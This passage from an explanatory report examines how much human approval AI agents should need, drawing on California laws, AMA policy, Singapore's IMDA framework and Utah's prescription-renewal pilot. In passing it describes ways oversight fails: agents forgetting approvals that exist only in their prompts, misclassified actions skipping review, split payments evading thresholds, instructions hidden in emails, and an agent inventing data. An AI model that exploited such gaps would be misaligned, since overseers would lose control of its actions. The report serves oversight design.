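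Lawmakers narrowed the bill under pressure. The California Hospital Association had opposed an early draft because it would have barred AI-enabled tools from any activity involving professional judgement. The hospital and medical associations were neutral on the final law, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language article relaying reporting by the Mercury News. Spokespeople for the bill's author and for the nurses' association that sponsored it gave no example of a current use that the law would stop. For now, the law may do more to block future agents than to change what clinics already do.

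The other law, SB 947, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to dismiss or discipline an employee. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that the law covers private and public employers from 1 July 2027. If an employer "primarily relies" on an automated system for such a decision, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use the result if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading.

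The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag to dismiss her. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would have made the same mistake as the system. Requiring corroboration is useful because it can lead reviewers to evidence the system did not have.

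SB 947 does not define "primarily relies", so an employer might call a score one factor among many and claim it had no duty to corroborate the score, even if managers followed it every time. The SCHUFA case raised a similar problem in Europe. Workers cannot sue under SB 947 itself. The labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it, according to the California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

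The law is also narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring, promotion and other employment decisions as well. An agent that rejects a job applicant therefore falls outside SB 947, although California's privacy rules may apply to it. Newsom objected that the earlier bill imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

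### What American physicians ask for

In June 2026 the AMA's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, adopted policies that would go further than the insurance rules. The AMA opposes using autonomous or even "semiautonomous" AI to replace a physician's review in coverage decisions. It also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind refusals, and to have their AI audited every year and whenever a model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. Audits after such changes matter for agents whose underlying models change often, because a new model could otherwise be used for months before the next annual audit.

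The AMA adopted a policy on AI in patient care that grew out of a resolution from Texas physicians. Pierce reports that it requires AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing and care management to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. Read strictly, the policy would rule out the later phases of the Utah pilot, when most renewals go through without prior approval.

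The AMA's August statement is more flexible. It names five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and training the next generation. It says that the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today" and accepts that some work can pass to other professionals, patients or technology. But it does not list the decisions that must stay with a physician. A clinic could cite it in support of delegating routine renewals, and a critic of that clinic could cite it too. (The AMA's October 2026 framework and the Utah Medical Licensing Board's objection to the renewal pilot come up in the section on earning autonomy in stages.)

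The AMA represents physicians, whose work and income are at stake and who have their own grievances against insurers. In a 2025 AMA survey cited in TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*, 61 per cent of physicians were alarmed by insurers' growing use of AI in prior authorisation, the approval a clinic must obtain before treatment. The AMA's self-interest is a reason to look elsewhere for support for its argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

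### Do other people want a person to decide?

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, install or use healthcare AI. They chose some participants deliberately and found others through referrals. They held the interviews between August and December 2025, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes, and identified themes by coding the transcripts.

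Nearly every participant said that current clinical systems need continuing human oversight, and one described them as "0% autonomous". Liability was part of the reason. One participant said a surgeon may not trust a tool because the surgeon is "on the hook" for the result. Participants also disagreed about what "agentic" means, and the researchers argue that this vagueness lets developers, hospitals and clinicians each shift responsibility to someone else. Participants were more comfortable with agents handling documentation, scheduling and billing, but one warned that unchecked errors in patient histories would eventually harm people.

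One participant also put prior authorisation among the safer uses because it does not generally involve patient safety. That is plausible for a clinic's agent that fills in the request form, but much less so for the insurer's agent that receives it, since a refusal can stop the treatment. Texas and California regulate the insurer's side of the process.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common these opinions are. Many of the participants build or study AI, and the study did not recruit patients as a group. The interviews ended just before Utah announced its pilot, so the finding that no fully autonomous clinical systems existed applies to late 2025.

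In 2026 the UK government published a summary of evidence from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which Britain's medicines and devices regulator had set up in September 2025. The evidence includes three online workshops run by the charity National Voices with 11 young people, 9 unpaid carers and 6 people with a learning disability. They discussed an AI note-taker, a triage and booking system, and a diagnostic tool. All three groups expected AI to support professional judgement and remain under human control, and they wanted to be able to speak to a person and opt out. The participants with a learning disability drew "red lines" around high-stakes decisions. The carers doubted that AI could pick up emotional context.

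The Health Foundation, a British charity, ran a larger exercise for the Commission with the polling company Ipsos. Seventy-five members of the public, in three places in England and Wales, attended three workshops where they heard from experts and worked through real uses of AI. They wanted regulation to put accuracy, effectiveness and human oversight first, to match its demands to the risk, and to continue after a product reached the market. This supports human oversight in general, but it does not establish that a clinician must approve every renewal. Rules matched to risk could equally allow lighter supervision of low-risk work.

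The British participants had time to think, so their answers are more informative than those from a quick poll. But attitudes do not show whether requiring a person's approval prevents harm. Someone may reasonably want a doctor to decide because a doctor listens, even if the doctor's involvement makes them no safer.

### Two people for a payment

Businesses had a version of this view long before AI. Under two-person authorisation, one employee enters a payment and another must release it before the bank sends the money. Firms often require this only for payments above a set amount. The rule makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and it gives the second employee a chance to notice mistakes. The second employee needs to know what a valid payment looks like, but mainly needs to be independent of the first, whereas the medical rules depend on professional judgement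 about an individual.

The second check is useful when it is independent of the first. Suppose two employees each miss one in ten forged changes to a supplier's bank details. If they check separately, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if the second employee looks only at a form that the first has completed, and the form looks the same whether the account is forged or real, the second check catches nothing and the firm still misses one in ten.

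The rule therefore depends on the second person having a separate login, evidence the first did not produce, time to examine it, and the freedom to refuse without fear of a superior. An invoice agent can undermine these conditions. If it updates the supplier's record from a forged email and then shows the manager a payment that matches the record, the manager's check adds little. If it uses the manager's login, it may be able to complete both steps itself. And if the manager who writes the agent's instructions also releases its payments, one person again controls the whole transaction, which the rule was meant to prevent.

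A firm can keep the benefit by treating the agent as the first person's tool, not the second person. Someone who did not set up the agent would confirm any new bank details with the supplier, then release the payment using a separate login. That takes longer than clicking "approve", and a firm with only one bookkeeper may need the owner to do it.

### Objections and replies

Some critics reject the assumption that a person makes better decisions than an AI. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* describes an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and others. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. They expect superior autonomous systems to be ready for some medical work by 2030. John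 Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, but this does not address the claim about outcomes. If physicians' changes to an agent's decisions made patients sicker on average, those who want to reserve these decisions for physicians would have to say how much health they would give up for accountability and human contact.

A more immediate problem is that requiring a qualified person to decide causes delay. Newsom also vetoed SB 903, a bill restricting AI in psychotherapy, after opponents said it would make clinicians repeatedly review and sign off on even routine AI activity. The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that he found it too broad but invited a narrower version. Supporters of reserved decisions can limit the delay by keeping the list short, as Texas does when it does not restrict administrative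 support. AI can also save time even when a clinician reviews its work. One participant in the interview study described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cut the clinician's work from fifteen minutes to five per patient, with the clinician still reviewing the settings. That is a single account, and there is much less time to save on a renewal that already takes a physician two minutes.

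Requiring a qualified person to decide can leave some patients without care. Someone who cannot get an appointment for six weeks, for example, may run out of blood pressure tablets if the agent is not allowed to renew the prescription. Supporters of AI therapy make the same argument, citing a shortage of clinicians. A state could let more pharmacists or nurses approve renewals, following the approach of SB 1120, which accepts any licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issue. Where no such professional is available, the case for requiring one is weak for a low-risk renewal but stronger for a new diagnosis or a refusal of treatment.

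The hardest objection to answer is that the person may approve decisions without assessing them. If a physician signs whatever the agent proposes, the patient gets no individual judgement, and the physician takes the blame for a decision he or she barely made. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues note that American malpractice law can already hold physicians responsible both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Naming a responsible person does not give that person the time or information to act responsibly. A later section discusses experiments on how often reviewers catch errors.

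Lawmakers can make it harder to sign off on a decision without reviewing it by specifying what the reviewer must do. Under SB 947, an investigator can ask which file or witness corroborated a dismissal, and an employer that can't answer will have trouble showing that it complied. AB 1979 gives an investigator less to check, because a clinic can reply that its physicians were always free to disagree.

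## The view that people should approve only risky or irreversible actions

A rule that a person must decide works well for refusing treatment or dismissing an employee, because each is a distinct event that someone can examine. Much of an agent's work is instead a series of small steps. To pay one supplier, the invoice agent may open a mailbox, read a file, search two databases, write an email, edit a record and send money. Most of these steps are trivial or easy to undo. Supporters of selective approval would let the agent take such steps alone and make it wait for a person only where a mistake would be serious or permanent. They treat a reviewer's attention as scarce and want to use it where it prevents the most harm.

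### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose the invoice agent takes 2,000 actions a day, including every file it opens, record it edits and payment it makes. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action needs 16.7 hours, more than two people's working day. If the reviewer approves only the riskiest 2 per cent and spends five minutes on each, the 40 approvals take 3.3 hours. Spending the same time on all 2,000 actions would allow six seconds for each, barely enough to open the invoice.

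Selective approval can also raise the share of wrong actions among those a person reviews. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in a day, 20 of them wrong, and the 40 sent for approval include 18 of the wrong ones. The reviewer then finds a fault in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent if every action needed approval, which should make it harder to fall into the habit of clicking "approve".

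The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. In this example, two wrong actions go through without anyone looking at them, and a worse sorting rule would let through more. Selective approval catches more errors than full approval only if

*share of errors sent to the reviewer × share caught in five minutes > share caught in 30 seconds.*

If reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors in five minutes and 40 per cent in 30 seconds, spending five minutes on each risky action catches more errors than spending 30 seconds on every action only if the sorting flags more than half of all errors. If reviewers catch 70 per cent in 30 seconds, the sorting must flag more than 87.5 per cent. These catch rates are invented, and a later section discusses measured ones. The comparison also counts every error equally, though a firm would rather miss ten misfiled notes than one forged bank account.

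Similar reasoning applies to a single approval. Five minutes of a reviewer's time costs about $4 at $48 an hour. If one action in 1,000 goes wrong and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the faults, approval is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds $4 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8), or $5,000. A firm can estimate the possible loss on a supplier payment, but a clinic would struggle to put a dollar value on the harm from a renewal.

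### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published a detailed framework along these lines to guide organisations, though it is not legally binding. The agency launched it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May with industry feedback and new case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

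IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts. An organisation should first assess the risks and limit them by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and data. It should then make people "meaningfully accountable", which includes deciding where the agent needs approval. The third part covers technical controls, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The fourth covers users, who need to know what the agent can do and how to supervise it.

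Approval is therefore a small part of the framework, and IMDA would rather remove a risk than ask someone to approve it. If an agent doesn't need a tool, the organisation should block the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act through chat applications, applies the same principle to approvals. It recommends enforcing them in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may "forget" a requirement that exists only in its instructions.

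IMDA assesses risk by how severe and how likely a failure would be. Severity depends on how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, and how much it can change and whether those changes can be reversed. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to plan, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to untrusted material. It also rises when an outside company runs the agent, because the organisation using it sees less of what it does. IMDA notes that an action may be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract, even when the record is easy to edit.

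IMDA then suggests four triggers for a checkpoint:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
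- Limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Read literally, these triggers would cover every prescription renewal and supplier payment. If 300 of the invoice agent's 2,000 daily actions are payments, spending five minutes on each approval takes 25 hours, which is more time than it would take to glance at all 2,000 actions. IMDA presents the triggers as examples and elsewhere describes an agent that asks for approval only when a payment is above a set amount. A firm can therefore choose a threshold, but the framework gives no method for calculating one.

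An approval request should be short, state the risk clearly and leave out raw logs. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit a complicated plan as well as accept or reject it, and requiring a written reason before the reviewer decides on a high-risk action. The system should refuse by default if reviewers are unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. That makes sense for a payment to an unknown account, but a clinic would also need someone on call to deal with blocked renewals.

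IMDA accepts that checkpoints do not eliminate automation bias and that too many may encourage it. It recommends auditing the reviewers as well as the agent. Organisations should track the override rate (the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change) and how long each review takes, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving without looking. Reviewers should learn the agent's common failures and know enough about the work to judge it. Like Passi and Singh, IMDA cautions that an agent's explanation may not reflect its actual reasoning.

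### How companies sort their agents' actions

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent. According to IMDA, the company first scored each kind of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these once the employee who made the request confirms its proposal, and a reviewer regularly audits a cross-section of them. For the next 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes.

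Dayos describes every action in the lowest tier as reversible, but the effects of a password reset can't always be reversed. If an impostor requests the reset and confirms the proposal, the company can lock the account again, but it can't take back what the impostor read or copied. The boundary between tiers is also hard to draw. Access requests are in the lowest tier and permission changes are in the highest, although granting an access request may itself change someone's permissions.

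Whether CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, needs approval depends on the tool it uses. It can read files without approval but must ask before editing them, and approval to edit lasts for one session. It must also ask before running a command on the computer, but that approval is permanent for the project or command. Network requests need approval too. Teams can loosen these defaults for a prototype, or tighten them for a project with access to passwords or live systems.

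CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, for example, it tells the engineer where the copy will go and that the original will not change. This helps a reviewer judge the command, but only if the explanation matches what the command does.

Permanently approving a command saves many interruptions but relies on later uses resembling the first. In IMDA's example, an engineer has approved a command that fetches a page of documentation, but a later version also writes an unexpected file to the computer. CodeBuddy's monitoring can flag the change and require fresh approval. The protection then depends on the monitor recognising a suspicious command, because the engineer's original approval did not screen later versions.

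GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. It began with its own employees, low-risk systems and no connections to outside tools. When it prepared to expand, it let users choose a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the agent can run some commands without approval. The sandbox limits the damage from a bad command, so people need to review fewer commands.

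Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has a person approve a batch of actions in advance. Before its payroll agent begins the monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which employee records the agent may use, the rates that apply, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The director can consider the limits carefully once, without having to make hundreds of small decisions. An error within the limits could still go through, such as crediting one employee's expense claim to another.

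The companies contributed these four case studies about their own systems, and none reports how many harmful actions passed without approval. The case studies are good evidence that organisations can sort an agent's actions, but weak evidence that they sort them accurately.

### Matching oversight to the action

Researchers, AI developers and government safety institutes reached a similar position after an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Their consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is that people can't approve every action in a long chain. They call for human decisions at defined points, based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Organisations can combine approval with live monitoring, batch review and checks by other AI systems, and relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

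The consensus is also that developers should build agents that can pause and ask for a decision, and that deployers should choose which actions require one. When an agent delegates to other agents, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep oversight coherent across the whole chain. In the invoice example, the software company would provide the pause, but the firm would have to decide that a changed bank account triggers it.

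### What an agent can do and what it may do

A more capable agent should not necessarily have more freedom. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare an agent to an employee who can do a task alone but still needs a manager's approval. The researchers work at ExxonMobil and designed their framework for the company's internal reviews of AI projects.

They rate capability and permission separately, each on five levels. The capability scale runs from a model that recognises patterns to a system that could run an entire operation. The permission scale runs as follows:

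1. A person calls the agent for each bounded task.
2. The agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
3. The agent acts under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible or have some other safeguard.
4. People set the goal and the limits but do not supervise individual steps, even irreversible ones.
5. People set policies, and the agent makes decisions within them.

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of permission it could have. They then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether the actions can be reversed and who would be accountable for a failure. If not, they choose a lower level. An application that is too risky even at the lowest level needs redesigning before deployment. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three levels.

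One of their two deployed examples is a system that finds and repairs gaps in a data platform for drilling-sensor readings. The system is capable of level 4, since it can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair. ExxonMobil allows it only level 3 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt dependent data. A person monitors the results and approves consequential repairs.

The other example is a system that helps engineers review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It could work at level 3 but is allowed only to give advice, because correct interpretation often requires an engineer's judgement and a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. This gives an engineer a chance to reject a mistaken recommendation before anyone acts on it.

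The data platform also shows that people can reverse a mistake only after they notice it. Zheng and colleagues justify level 3 partly by saying that people can reverse the repairs, but they also warn that a bad repair may silently reduce the quality of the data. Other teams may act on the bad data before anyone finds the fault. It would therefore be better to consider how soon someone would notice a mistake, as well as whether they could undo it.

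The two examples show how ExxonMobil made its choices but do not compare error rates at different permission levels. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to evaluate the framework across more applications, including whether reviewers assign levels consistently.

### What financial supervisors ask for

Financial firms already monitor employees who can move clients' money, so their supervisors have had to consider what changes when an AI agent does that work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

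In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA raises the concern that agents may act "without human validation and approval", but it does not require approval for particular actions. DLA Piper (2025) notes that FINRA presents its measures on agents as ones firms "may want to consider". The law firm expects FINRA to look for at least some human oversight, or adapted quality checks, when judging whether a firm's supervision is adequate.

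FINRA's more general advice on generative AI includes having people validate the AI's outputs, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Validating an output does not always mean approving an action. For example, a supervisor might check that an agent has accurately summarized a client's instructions without deciding whether the agent should place the trade. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reports that FINRA asked firms in January 2026 how they were approaching agents.

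The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. It consulted on them from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The proposals cover AI agents. They call for human oversight and other controls in proportion to the importance of the risk, according to Fintech News Singapore. On that basis, a bank would need stronger oversight of an agent that transfers deposits than of one that summarises meetings.

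A separate industry paper under an MAS initiative deals more directly with approval. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes the paper's framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which covers how an institution authorises an agent's actions, when and how it brings in a person, and what it records at each decision. The framework is not a rule for banks; the chairman of MAS called it a "potential approach", according to Fintech News Singapore.

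### Checkpoints for the two agents

The table applies the main tests in IMDA's framework to the renewal and invoice agents. The ratings and checkpoints are illustrative. A real clinic or firm would set them using its own records of errors and losses.

| Action | Impact of a mistake | Can someone reverse it? | Data sensitivity | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal agent reads the label and searches the pharmacy network | Low at first, but later steps depend on it | Yes, before the renewal goes out | High | No approval; access only to this patient's records |
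| Renewal agent renews a stable prescription | Moderate | Only until the patient takes the drug | High | Physician approves, unless the clinic has judged this group of renewals low-risk |
| Renewal agent renews despite a new symptom or missing test | High | Only until the patient takes the drug | High | Physician approves |
| Renewal agent refuses a renewal | High if the patient runs out | Yes, if someone acts in time | High | Physician reviews the refusal before the supply ends |
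| Invoice agent matches an invoice to an order | Low | Yes, before payment | Moderate | No approval |
| Invoice agent pays a known supplier a small, matching amount | Low | Often difficult | Moderate | No individual approval; daily and monthly limits |
| Invoice agent pays a large or mismatched invoice | High | Often difficult | Moderate | Manager approves |
| Supplier's bank details change | High | The record, yes; money already sent, often not | High | Agent has no permission; a person calls the supplier |

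Neither irreversibility nor impact is an adequate trigger for approval on its own. A firm may never recover a mistaken $40 payment, but checking every $40 payment could cost more than the mistakes. A wrong refusal can be serious for the patient, but a physician who sees it the same day can still correct it, so review after the fact may be enough.

Data sensitivity needs its own column because an agent can cause harm without changing anything. If the renewal agent reads another patient's record, its operator or an attacker may learn what the record contains, and the clinic can't reverse that. Restricting access prevents such disclosures more reliably than asking a physician to approve each search.

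The routine renewal row is the hardest to settle. IMDA includes final healthcare decisions among its high-stakes examples, which suggests that a person should approve every renewal. Supporters of selective approval could reply that a stable patient on an unchanged dose faces less risk than the category suggests. Those who want to reserve clinical decisions for people would still want someone to consider the individual patient.

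### Harmless steps that add up

A checkpoint that examines one action at a time may miss harm that comes from several actions combined. Suppose the invoice agent needs approval for payments above $1,000. A fraudster can avoid the checkpoint by sending ten false invoices for $900 each instead of one for $9,000. The agent could also bypass it unintentionally by splitting a large order into instalments.

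An agent that renews prescriptions can create a risk gradually, through decisions that may each look routine. Eight consecutive 90-day renewals of lisinopril cover almost two years. The drug can affect the kidneys, and the patient may have gone all that time without a blood test, yet every renewal would pass a check of the dose and the latest patient interview.

Early mistakes can also spread. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock in later steps. A manager who approves the final order may see that it matches the inventory record without knowing that the record is false.

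Supporters can respond by adding checkpoints for totals and sequences. The firm could limit monthly payments to each supplier, and the clinic could require physician review after a set number of consecutive renewals. IMDA also recommends automated monitoring for unusual sequences of actions. These measures work well for patterns that someone has anticipated. A fraudster who uses ten supplier names will avoid a limit on each supplier, so the firm would also need to compare bank accounts and addresses.

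A data leak can also result from a combination of ordinary steps, such as when an agent reads a confidential file and later sends a request to an outside website. Tencent's defaults would let CodeBuddy read the file but require approval for the request. The request may look harmless to the engineer approving it unless they know what the agent read earlier.

### Actions in the wrong category

Under selective approval, nobody reviews an action that has been wrongly classified as safe. If the agent classifies its own actions, the same error may cause both a bad action and a wrong risk rating. For example, an agent that mistakes a forged email for a genuine one will probably rate the new bank details as routine. Feng and colleagues raised this concern about agents that ask for approval only when they recognise an action as consequential.

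A better design uses software outside the agent to decide which actions need approval, based on facts it can check, such as whether a supplier's account number has changed. New kinds of action can require approval until someone has classified them. Fixed rules have gaps too. For example, a rule that checks only the amount and the account would allow a payment for goods the firm never ordered.

Reviewers can look for such gaps by sampling the actions that needed no approval, but they need large samples to find rare errors. In the earlier example, 1,960 actions a day go through without approval. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 of them at random and finds no errors. If 6 per cent of the actions were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. An error rate above 6 per cent is therefore unlikely, but a rate of 6 per cent would still mean about 118 wrong actions a day.

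To show with similar confidence that fewer than one action in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer would need to check about 3,000 cases without finding an error. At 50 cases a day and five minutes per case, this would take 60 days and 250 hours of work. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error and that the agent does not change during the review. A firm can reduce the work by sampling more heavily just below its approval thresholds, where a wrong classification is likely to do the most harm, but it would then learn less about the remaining actions.

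Selective approval can miss risky actions that are wrongly classified as safe. Full approval also misses errors, however, especially when reviewers spend only 30 seconds on each case, and a wrongly classified $40 payment does little damage. The comparison no longer favors selective approval when one missed action can be catastrophic. For such actions, the firm should remove the agent's permission to take them instead of relying on the classification to send them to a reviewer.

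### Chains of several agents

Dividing work among agents can make each one easier to limit, but it can also hide the consequential step. For example, one agent might read supplier emails, a second maintain supplier records and a third pay invoices. If the first passes on a forged change of bank details and the second records it as an ordinary update, the third sees an approved supplier, a matching invoice and an account that agrees with the record. A checkpoint that examines only the third agent's work may find nothing unusual.

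Warnings can also get lost when agents hand work to each other. If each of five handovers has an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving a warning, the warning reaches the reviewer only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). Agents may also work against each other. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount.

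Zheng and colleagues respond by assessing the system as a whole, much as the European Commission would under the AI Act. In their data platform, each agent reaches level 3 on its own, but together they reach level 4 because they can complete the full sequence from finding a gap to repairing it.

For the invoice agents, the most useful checkpoint would be in the bank portal, where it would apply whichever agent requested the payment. The approval screen would need to show where the account number came from and when it last changed. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person, team or supervising agent, so that a reviewer can trace such a change. It also recommends that agents exchange information in fixed formats, which makes it harder for instructions hidden in an email to pass from one agent to the next.

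These measures are harder to apply when the agents belong to different organisations. A firm may be able to trace its own agent's actions but have no access to the records of a supplier's agent. The pharmaceutical company MSD deals with this by preventing agents in vendors' software from acting outside that software by default. Its staff can still use the agents for approved purposes within each product, but they lose some automation between products.

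## The view that an agent should earn autonomy in stages

Supporters of staged autonomy want people to check everything an agent does at first, then check less as its results justify it. Oversight would then depend on the agent's record, whereas a clinic that sorts the agent's actions by risk has to guess at the start how often the agent gets each one wrong. Utah has publicly tried the staged approach, with stages that the state and Doctronic agreed on in advance.

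### The agent as a trainee

Hospitals have long given new doctors autonomy in stages. A medical graduate in Britain works under supervision for about a year on provisional registration before gaining full registration. Even senior doctors have a yearly appraisal and go through revalidation every five years. Similarly, an accounts department might let a new clerk prepare payments but not release them, then release payments up to $500, and later up to $10,000. The supervisor learns how good the newcomer is by watching real work, and mistakes do little harm in the meantime because someone senior catches most of them.

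Close supervision of an agent protects patients and produces evidence, because a physician who checks a prescription renewal can stop a bad one, and the verdict goes into the agent's record. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, would go further and license AI tools much as states license clinicians. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, he argues that medicine adopted common standards to protect patients from unproven practitioners, and that AI tools now need them too.

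The comparison with a medical trainee has limits. A trainee who handles lisinopril safely has learned something about kidneys and will apply it to other drugs, but an agent may be reliable with one drug and poor with the next. A fault in an agent can also affect everyone who uses it, whereas a careless trainee harms only his or her own patients. A company can replace an agent's underlying model overnight. A record of good work therefore supports more autonomy only for the tasks it covers and the version of the agent that did them.

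### What Utah waived

Software that authorises a prescription renewal would normally be practising without a licence. In 2024, Utah's legislature set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with the power to suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time. The office granted Doctronic such a waiver with the consent of the state's licensing division, which promised not to act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as it keeps to the terms of its agreement with the office. The waiver also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

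Under one clause, the division will not pursue a physician for unprofessional conduct if the physician is named as the prescriber on a renewal but relies on the agent and never deals with the patient. The clause appears to protect physicians who only lend their names, not those who review cases carelessly. It still removes one of the safeguards that supporters of reserved decisions value most, the risk that a professional could lose a licence.

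Patients who are harmed can still sue Doctronic, and privacy law still applies. Federal law does too, so the pilot also depends on federal regulators not intervening. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

The waiver lasts 12 months from the last signature, on 24 October 2025. The company may ask for one extension of up to another 12 months, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

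### The permitted drugs

The agreement lists 192 drugs. They range from vitamin E and melatonin to apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them. The list excludes controlled substances and injections. Clinical experts who advised the state before launch had several riskier drugs removed, but the agreement puts every remaining drug through the same three phases.

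In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed dropping flecainide from the drugs the agent could renew and tightening the rules for others. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it proposed bleeding-related screening questions before every renewal, a first supply of only 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and physician reviews twice a year after that. It also proposed stopping the agent from renewing short courses of steroids by itself and requiring a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

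The Office also defended the original list by saying it excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with its proposals for new blood tests. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised the concerns publicly, and the changes did not come from the pilot's results. People who knew the drugs could see these risks without waiting for the agent to make a mistake, so a staged scheme still needs experts to decide what the agent should never be allowed to learn on patients.

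### Three phases

In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the agent sends renewals itself, and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and examine the whole system once a year.

News reports differ on how long the first two phases last. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico story, said that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement sets the threshold at the first 250 patients, with no separate count for each class. The list has nine classes, so a count by class would require 2,250 reviews. Under the agreement, 250 patients with one request each would average little more than one patient per drug.

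The second phase has caused similar confusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10 per cent of cases. But the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients and introduces sampling only in phase three. In April 2026, the state described phase two in much the same way as the agreement, with a clinician's review required soon after the prescription goes out.

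The conditions for moving from one phase to the next are much vaguer. The agreement names several measures, including how often the agent approves a request, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it sets no required level for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says, without giving a number, that the company must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins.

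Utah did set numerical terms for Legion, another company in its programme, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Legion's agent screens for suicidal thoughts and mania before it renews a prescription.

| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | More than 98% |
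| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
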